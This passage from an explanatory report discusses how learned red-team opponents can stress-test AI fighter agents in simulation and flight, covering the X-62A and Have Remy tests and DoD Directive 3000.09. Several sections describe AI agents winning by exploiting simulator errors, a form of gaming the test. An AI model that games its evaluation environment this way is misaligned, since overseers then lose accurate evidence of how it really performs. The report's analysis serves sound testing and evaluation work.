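| 2 | Mass, drag and engine response vary by a few percent | 140 | 98 |
| 3 | The fight moves to a second simulator | 98 | 63 |
| 4 | A human reviewer examines the replays | 63 | 45 |

The first three steps take 8,760 fights, or at most 730 hours of simulated flight. In this example, the reviewer removes 12 defeats because red flew through blue's position without a collision, and six because red reacted to an aircraft its sensors could not have detected. If 30 of the remaining 45 defeats begin with the same mistimed turn, the developers may have only a few faults to fix.

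The pass mark affects the count. A defeat that recurs 70 percent of the time has a 98 percent chance of passing a given step, but the chance is only 5 percent for one that recurs 30 percent of the time. Losing 30 percent of the fights from some position would still be serious, so testers should record the number of wins as well as whether each defeat passed.

Sensor noise can also cause defeats by itself, so testers should fly blue against its usual scripted threats with the same noise. If blue now loses to those as well, red's wins may come more from blue's poor tolerance of noise than from the original weakness.

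The second simulator needs a similar check, in which both agents first show that they can still fly and beat simple opponents there. Strand and colleagues warn that agents can fail in environments only slightly different from their training environment, and built LEAD partly so that developers could expose agents to several simulations. Gorton and colleagues stress that observations and actions must have matching formats when an agent moves between simulators. If one simulator gives headings in degrees and the other in radians, red will fly badly and stop winning, even though blue's weakness is real.

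### Real weaknesses that look strange

A careful review can also discard real weaknesses. If each of the four steps wrongly removes 10 percent of the real weaknesses it receives, about 66 percent survive all four. Blue's weakness may persist after the simulator is changed, even if red's policy can no longer exploit it. For example, after a small change in drag, red might lose a fight because it turns half a second too late, when a little more training would restore its advantage.

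Testers can check for this by retraining red briefly under the changed conditions. In the example, the four steps discard 155 defeats. If the testers retrain red on a random sample of 31 of them and it wins convincingly again in six, about 30 of the 155 were probably discarded too soon. This check also shows whether the altered simulator is removing artifacts or just making it harder for red to win.

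Human reviewers are especially likely to reject behavior that no pilot would choose. In Have Remy, the missile-evasion project, an agent flying a real F-16 turned left by banking right and pushing the nose away, instead of banking left and pulling. The push lifted the crew out of their seats before the aircraft went into a dive, James Wang, a flight test engineer aboard, told Aerospace America. A reviewer who saw the maneuver only in simulation might have blamed a bad flight model.

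Fighter pilots have good reason to avoid such maneuvers, since people tolerate being pushed up out of their seats much less well than being pressed down into them. An uncrewed enemy has no such limit. Similarly, peacetime rules restrict head-on gun attacks to protect pilots in training, but an enemy may accept a high risk of collision if its aircraft is cheap and has nobody aboard.

Reviewers should identify what has to be true for a tactic to work, rather than ask whether it looks realistic. If the tactic requires red to pass within 50 feet of blue, they can add collisions to the simulator and rerun the fight. If they can't name a false assumption behind the tactic, they should keep the defeat on the list, however strange it looks.

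### Remedies and their costs

Randomizing the simulator's parameters makes red practice in many slightly different simulators. If ξ stands for a set of values for mass, drag, sensor error and so on, red learns to maximize

average over ξ of J_b(*r*; ξ)

where J_b is its expected return against the frozen blue agent. Suppose one tactic wins 90 percent of fights when red's engine is strong but only 20 percent when it is weaker, while another always wins 60 percent. If red trains equally often with each engine, the first tactic averages 55 percent, and red learns the second.

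Varying the simulator's parameters during training takes little programming but usually makes training longer, because red has to cope with more situations. It also covers only the parameters that the developers vary, so changing an aircraft's mass won't add a collision rule that the simulator lacks. If the ranges are too wide, red may give up a tactic that would work against the real blue system but fails in unrealistic versions of the simulator.

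Penalties for implausible behavior need almost no extra computation, and they can target a problem already observed. In early flights of the X-62A, pilots found that an AI agent closed too aggressively for gun shots, and they suggested limiting its closing speed according to its distance from the target. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* (2025) reports that engineers added this constraint to the agent's training and that the agent was more precise and safer in the next tests. That agent was the system under test. The same constraint on a red agent could hide blue's weakness to a fast, reckless attack.

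Higher fidelity addresses missing or simplified features, but it takes engineering work and usually slows the simulator. Gorton and colleagues describe a need to balance flight models' sophistication against their speed. According to Search, most research teams also cannot use the powerful simulations owned by large defense contractors because distribution is restricted, and teams with access may need a long time to learn them. A practical compromise is to train in a fast simulator and use a detailed one only for defeats worth examining.

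Flight tests can reveal errors that nobody knew to look for, but they are by far the most expensive option. Search puts the investment behind DARPA's ACE program at tens of millions of dollars, with hundreds of experts and months of planning. Safety also limits what testers can fly. Shield AI describes a minimum separation of 1,000 feet and a floor of 10,000 feet for its X-62A flights, so testers couldn't fly the closest part of a head-on gun attack or see whether red can lure blue into the ground.

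| Remedy | What it handles best | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized parameters | Uncertain values, such as drag or sensor error | Longer training |
| Penalties | Artifacts that people have already recognized | Risk of hiding real weaknesses |
| Higher fidelity | Missing or simplified features | Engineering work and slower simulation |
| Flight tests | Errors that nobody suspected | Money, time and safety limits |

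### What the X-62A flights showed

The X-62A flights confirmed that agents trained in simulation can control a real fighter, but also that simulation does not match flight one-to-one. Shield AI calls this mismatch one of the most significant lessons of its tests. Its agents went through a detailed simulation and then a ground test with real aircraft hardware before they flew, yet the problem with closing speed emerged only when pilots flew with the agent.

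ACE's program manager said after the 2023 dogfights that gaps remained between simulated and real tests, according to Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight*. Officials withheld the win-loss ratios for national security reasons. Before an agent was ready to fly, Shield AI expected it to win more than 90 percent of its fights from offensive positions and to die in fewer than 10 percent from defensive ones. The company didn't publish the same measures from flight, so outsiders can't calculate how much performance the agents lost between simulation and flight.

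Flight results can also improve the simulator. If a real aircraft takes 0.3 seconds longer to roll than the simulated one, engineers can correct the model and replay red's earlier wins. But when the red aircraft is simulated, as in the 2022 dogfights, these flights don't check its flight model.

### Have Remy

Have Remy tested more directly whether randomized training carries over to flight. Students at the Air Force Test Pilot School worked with Lockheed Martin throughout 2025 to train agents that could evade missiles. The company developed dozens of agents and put them through simplified scenarios with randomized conditions, Aerospace America reported. Wang said the team hoped real conditions would fall within the range the agents had already encountered.

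The best agents moved on to medium-fidelity and then high-fidelity simulators. At the last stage before flight, students sat in a simulated cockpit and watched the maneuvers they expected to see in the air. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) says training took hours and used billions of simulated missions.

At least five agents then flew on the X-62A in about six flights that fall. A crew took off manually, chose an agent and a scenario on a tablet, and gave the agent control. The missile existed only in software. Each trial ended when the agent evaded the missile, the missile hit, or the aircraft exceeded a safety limit. Lockheed Martin counts more than 100 test points, or planned trials, across the flights.

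The agents mostly flew as the crews expected, for example by rolling upside down and pulling, or by weaving, but they sometimes used maneuvers that the pilots didn't recognize as missile evasion, like the outside turn described above. The students also tried software that monitored how closely the agents' flying matched their behavior in simulation. Engineers could recreate in the simulator what they saw in flight, then correct and test an agent within hours. The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) says it is unclear whether the team repeated this cycle of training and flying or went through it once.

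Three participants, one of them a Lockheed Martin manager, told Aerospace America that the agents had transferred from simulation to flight. This is encouraging evidence for the method, but the team has published no evasion rates, no measurements of the difference between simulated and real flight, and no comparison with agents trained without randomization. Without that comparison, the flights don't show how much the randomization helped.

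The participants stressed that they were testing whether the agents would fly the real aircraft as they had flown the simulated one, not whether the agents escaped every missile, since escape was impossible in some scenarios. The tests therefore provide little evidence of how realistic the simulated missile was, and an agent could have exploited its errors in flight just as it had in training.

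## Does a learned opponent behave like a thinking enemy?

Even in a simulator without errors, a learned opponent might fight in ways that no real enemy would. A "thinking enemy" can mean one that plays the best reply to blue, one that adapts during a fight or a campaign, or one that acts as a particular force would. Learned opponents come closest to the first. With memory they can also adapt within a fight, but ordinary training does nothing to make them fight like a particular air force.

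These qualities can conflict. If the best reply is to fly head-on at blue until the last second, an air force that values its pilots will probably avoid it. A pilot who follows that air force's doctrine exactly is a realistic enemy, but the pilot's tactics may be far from the best reply.

### The best reply as a limit

The main argument for learned opponents is that no enemy with the same aircraft, sensors and weapons can push blue's average result below its result against the best response, whatever that enemy is trying to do. But this limit covers only the result that the testers measure. An enemy that wants to record blue's radar signals, for example, may succeed even if it loses the fight.

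The limit also applies to an enemy that learns during the fight, as long as the search for the best response includes policies with memory. Suppose blue turns left on 80 percent of passes, and red wins a pass by guessing the direction. If red guesses at random on the first pass, notices the habit and then always guesses left, it wins an average of 74 percent of five passes. The best response is to guess left on every pass, which wins an average of 80 percent.

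A trained opponent only approximates the best response, so a real enemy could do better than the one in the test.

Another argument is that a learned opponent does not share all of the testers' assumptions. The people who script red and the people who build blue may have read the same doctrine and can overlook the same tactic. In *Design of Simulation-Based Pilot Training Systems Using Machine Learning Agents*, Källström, Granlund and Heintz asked experienced pilots what they need from simulated pilots. Some reasoned that learning agents could find and exploit flaws in tactics people had developed. A learned opponent is still only partly independent, because people choose its reward, sensors and starting positions.

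### Adapting during a fight

Most learned opponents stop learning when training ends. Gorton and colleagues found that in most air combat simulations, the agent acts only on what it observes at that moment. Such an opponent can fall for the same feint repeatedly because it has no record of the earlier ones.

Memory lets a fixed network behave differently as a fight goes on. One system in the survey by Gorton and colleagues takes as input 30 variables from the current time step and the five before it. Others use the last four observations. Bae and colleagues found that adding a memory layer substantially improved their agents, especially when the agents could see less of the situation.

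These memories are often short. An agent that observes the situation once a second and keeps the last four observations can tell whether an aircraft is turning, but not how that aircraft avoided a missile a minute ago.

A poker experiment measures the effect of a longer memory more clearly. Murgoci and colleagues built an agent with one network that summarizes each earlier hand against the same opponent and another that combines the summaries. After training, they tested the same agent with and without access to the earlier hands. The table shows its average winnings in big blinds per hand.

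| Game and opponents | With earlier hands | Earlier hands hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker, opponents from training | 1.10 | 0.54 |
| Leduc poker, new opponents | 1.16 | 0.52 |
| Kuhn poker, opponents from training | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| Kuhn poker, new opponents | 0.10 | 0.03 |

In Leduc poker, about half of the agent's winnings came from remembering earlier hands. The network's weights were the same whether or not it could see those hands, so it was adapting without further training. It also did as well against new opponents as against familiar ones, so it had learned to recognize styles of play instead of memorizing individual players. Hiding the earlier hands may have handicapped the agent in other ways, because it had trained with them. However, a separate agent that trained without this memory, and without the deliberately weak opponents, won about 0.5 in Leduc, similar to the first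 agent with the earlier hands hidden.

Nearly all the test opponents played in a fixed style, although one in Kuhn poker switched between two styles every 50 hands. The results therefore provide little evidence about a contest in which both sides keep adapting. This limitation matters less for testing a frozen blue agent, whose policy doesn't change either.

Red gains little from this kind of memory if it trains against only one version of blue, because it learns that version's habits during training. Testers have to vary blue during training to get an opponent that adapts. Suppose red is equally likely to face either of two versions. One turns left 80 percent of the time, the other 30 percent, and red again wins by guessing the direction. Without memory, red does best by always guessing left, which wins 55 percent of the time. If it remembers one earlier turn and guesses that blue will repeat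 it, it wins 63 percent of the time. If it has seen enough turns to identify the version, it wins 75 percent of the time.

Testers could use the latest and saved earlier versions of blue for this. They could then hide red's memory of earlier passes, as in the poker experiment, and see how far its win rate falls. If it doesn't fall, red isn't adapting, even if its network contains a memory layer.

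### Adapting over a campaign

A real enemy also adapts between fights, when pilots compare notes and commanders change tactics. But it gets far less practice than a learned opponent, since an air force might see only a few dozen engagements with blue and never obtain blue's software.

The usual reply is to limit red's access to blue. In the patrol study, the intruder had a limited time to watch, and Bui and colleagues trained an imitator on recorded contests. Testers could combine the two ideas by training red only against an imitation of blue built from a fixed number of recordings. They would then fly red against the real blue agent. Repeating this with 10, 100 and 1,000 recordings would show how much an enemy has to see before it can threaten blue.

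Rare faults would be hard to learn this way. If a fault shows up in one fight out of 50, an enemy that has watched 30 fights has a 45 percent chance of having seen it. After 150 fights, the chance is 95 percent. The enemy still has to recognize the fault and work out how to cause it.

Unlimited access is still useful as a worst case, since an enemy might capture a drone or steal its software. But testers who report only that case can't tell a commander whether an enemy would find blue's weakness in the first week of a war or never.

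Testers could imitate a campaign by letting both sides update in turn. After every 30 fights, both sides would receive the recordings. Red would get a fixed amount of training time, and blue's developers would get their normal time for an update. Testers could then usefully measure how quickly each side recovers after the other changes. If red needs 60 fights to adapt to a change in blue, and blue's developers need the equivalent of 300 to repair the fault red exploits, blue will spend most of the campaign at a disadvantage, even if every repair works.

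### Options missing from the simulator

A learned opponent can choose only from the actions that its developers have modeled. In the survey by Gorton and colleagues, about half of the 24 groups of studies included weapons, but only three gave agents control of their radar, three included countermeasures and two included jamming. If red can't switch its radar off, it can't approach silently and switch it on at the last moment, so testers won't learn whether blue could cope with that tactic.

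Developers can add these functions, although each one makes the search larger. They can also give red a missile with a longer range than any known missile. But there is no good solution when the enemy fields something that nobody on the testers' side has thought of, because more training won't help red discover a weapon that isn't in the simulator.

A learned opponent can reproduce only some of an enemy's deception. It can mislead another program if the rules allow it, as the attacker that beat KataGo did by using apparently dead stones as bait. But a real enemy can also mislead the people who prepare the test. Källström and colleagues point out that live exercises risk revealing systems' performance and tactics to opponents. An air force that knows this may keep its best tactics out of its exercises, and intelligence estimates based on those exercises will then be too low. Testers can guard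 against this by running some searches with red's limits set well above those estimates.

A real enemy may also avoid the fight, perhaps to wait for blue to run low on fuel or to attack something else. In a simulated duel, a red aircraft that flies away usually gets a draw or a poor score.

Testers can allow for this by simulating the mission instead of the duel. Källström and colleagues describe a scenario in which two fighters patrol an area containing three valuable assets while two hostile aircraft approach. If red's reward depends on damage to the assets, one aircraft can learn to draw the defenders away while the other attacks, a tactic that could work even against a blue agent that wins every duel.

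Nor do real enemies pursue a single fixed reward. Orders change, and a pilot told to hold a position at all costs will accept risks that a pilot on reconnaissance won't. Training several opponents with different rewards covers some of this variety. Developers can also keep the parts of the reward separate and give red their relative importance as an input:

*u* = *w*₁ · (blue lost) − *w*₂ · (red lost) − *w*₃ · (missiles used)

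During training, the program varies the weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃ from fight to fight, so that a single policy learns to act under each combination. Testers can then raise *w*₂ halfway through a fight to represent an order to withdraw. They still have to decide which weights are plausible, and red has no goals beyond those in the formula.

### What pilots want from a simulated enemy

Pilots who train against simulated enemies have their own views on what makes one lifelike. The Swedish user study began with interviews of three pilots, followed by a written survey that 25 pilots answered, according to Gorton and colleagues. The survey respondents came from the Swedish Air Force and Saab, and rated statements about simulated pilots from 1 to 10 for three stages of training.

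For basic training, the pilots wanted predictable enemies, because surprises distract someone who is still learning how a sensor works. For training in tactical procedures, they also wanted enemies to use advanced tactics, and for full missions, they wanted enemies to follow doctrine as well. At every stage, they considered it important that an instructor could explain an enemy's behavior afterward.

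In the two later stages, the pilots also wanted enemies to perform realistically, which meant sometimes firing missiles or flying evasive maneuvers imperfectly. Experienced pilots make mistakes in combat, and trainees need to practice exploiting those mistakes, so human role-players sometimes make small ones on purpose.

An opponent's deliberate mistakes help a trainee but waste a red team's time, because they fail to expose faults in blue that a better opponent would have found. The survey is therefore a better guide to building a training partner than to building an opponent that searches for failures. Its sample was also small and came from one country.

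The study also gives some reason for caution about using human role-players as the standard for realism. In the patrol scenario, Källström and colleagues describe a red pilot who weighs the trainees' needs as well as the tactical situation when deciding whether to press an attack. A wartime enemy wouldn't consider the trainees' needs, so flying against human red pilots doesn't automatically test blue against a thinking enemy either.

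The researchers also tested how well learned agents work alongside people. Three defending aircraft had to intercept three intruders, and in some runs a person flew one of the defenders. Teams succeeded 80 percent of the time with or without a person. But the learned agents turned almost constantly, while the people flew straight for much of the time. The agents' reward didn't penalize abrupt flying, so training didn't discourage it. The experiment was small, with three simulator engineers who each flew five runs, but it shows how an agent can do a job about as well as a person while behaving differently.

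### Learning from human pilots

Developers who want red to fly like a person can use imitation learning, which trains it on recordings of people flying. Only two of the 24 groups in the survey by Gorton and colleagues used this method.

The simplest method, behavior cloning, trains a network to predict what the pilot did in each recorded situation. Its main problem is that small errors add up. One slightly wrong turn puts the aircraft where the pilot never was, and the recordings contain no example of what to do there. If a cloned policy chooses once a second and each choice has a 1 percent chance of being bad, it has a 55 percent chance of getting through a minute without a bad choice, but only a 5 percent chance of getting through five minutes.

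With a method called DAgger, developers address this by letting the cloned policy fly, then asking the pilot what to do in the situations it reached. They add the answers to the recordings and train the policy again. This fills the most important gaps, but it takes up the time of pilots, who are scarce.

Inverse reinforcement learning infers what a pilot was trying to achieve instead of copying each action. Suppose a pilot attacks only when the chance of shooting blue down is more than twice the chance of being shot down. If a kill is worth 1 and turning away is worth 0, the pilot is acting as though being shot down is worth −2. Developers can train red with those values and let it find its own tactics. Red would then search for the best reply to blue while being as cautious as the human pilot, which seems more useful for red-teaming than copying the pilot's maneuvers.

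All three methods depend on whose flying was recorded. A developer is more likely to have recordings of friendly pilots playing red than of the enemy's own pilots. If those friendly pilots made deliberate mistakes to help their trainees, a cloned policy will learn them too.

### Learned and language-model commanders

Another way to make red more lifelike is to separate tactical decisions from flying. In the F-16 agents that Selmonaj and colleagues connected to VR-Forces in 2025, a commander policy chooses among three maneuver policies. Human pilots also make some decisions at this level and leave the details to practiced procedures.

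Having a commander choose among three policies makes red's behavior easier to follow. An instructor can see from a log when red switched from attacking to fleeing, but not why. It also restricts red, which cannot set a trap unless one of the three policies has learned how.

Selmonaj and colleagues report no results from flights in which people meet these agents. They plan to record how people and agents interact, ask pilots for feedback, and add imitation learning to the agents' self-play. So far, their work shows that people can meet learned opponents in a realistic simulator, but it doesn't show whether pilots find those opponents convincing.

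A language model could take the commander's place. It would read a written order, a summary of enemy doctrine and a description of the situation, then choose a target and a maneuver policy every few seconds. The learned policies would still fly the aircraft. Testers could change red's mission by rewriting the order, without retraining, and a language model could draw on a much wider range of plans than a commander with three options. It could also give reasons for its choices, although those reasons may not be what produced them.

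Knowing doctrine doesn't guarantee good decisions against an opponent who hides information. Murgoci and colleagues, citing a 2026 benchmark, report that language models struggle to match specialized programs at poker, especially against equilibrium players. This is only indirect evidence about combat, where trained policies would handle much of the work.

Testers could measure what a language-model commander adds by replacing it with one that picks among the same policies at random, then with a learned commander. If blue does equally well against all three, the language model may have made red's plans easier to read without making them harder to beat. Testers should also give the language model the same order many times. If it always chooses the same plan, it is no more varied than a script, but if its choice changes each time, testers will need to run many more fights to evaluate it.

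### Adaptive adversaries in Directive 3000.09

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) sets the rules for developing and using autonomous functions in weapons. It requires testing to give sufficient confidence that a weapon will work as expected in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt and use realistic, practicable countermeasures. It does not specify how testers should represent such an adversary.

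The directive may soon change. In March, the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed the January 2023 version as the latest. On June 5, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The order refers to rapidly evolving AI capabilities and respect for the chain of command, but the clause on the update doesn't mention adversaries or testing.

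Senator Gallego (2026) asked the defense secretary in a letter that month what would reduce the risks if a revision sped up fielding or shortened testing and evaluation. In late July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described the update as still pending. The deadline passed on September 3, and no revised text appears to be public as of early October.

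If the 2023 requirement remains in place, a high score against scripted threats won't meet it, because a script doesn't change in response to blue's weaknesses. A single frozen learned opponent has the same limitation if it trained against an older version of blue. New opponents trained against the version of blue that the armed forces intend to use would provide stronger evidence, especially if they included some with memory and some that learned only from recordings.

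In the directive, "practicable" matters as much as "adapt". Suppose red finds one countermeasure after studying 20 recorded fights, and a human pilot can reproduce it in eight out of ten attempts. Red finds another only after 20 million steps of practice, and it works only when red can read blue's network during the fight. The first is much closer to what the directive describes, even if the second wins more often. Testers should record what information red needed, how many fights it took to find the tactic, and what equipment the tactic requires.

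They should also give the winning tactics to human pilots, who can vary them in ways the trained policy can't, as the Go expert did with the ring attack. If a pilot's variation still works after blue's developers have fixed the original fault, the fix was probably too narrow.

Outsiders can't tell whether any weapon has gone through tests like these. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has said little about how it applies the directive or which weapons it has reviewed.
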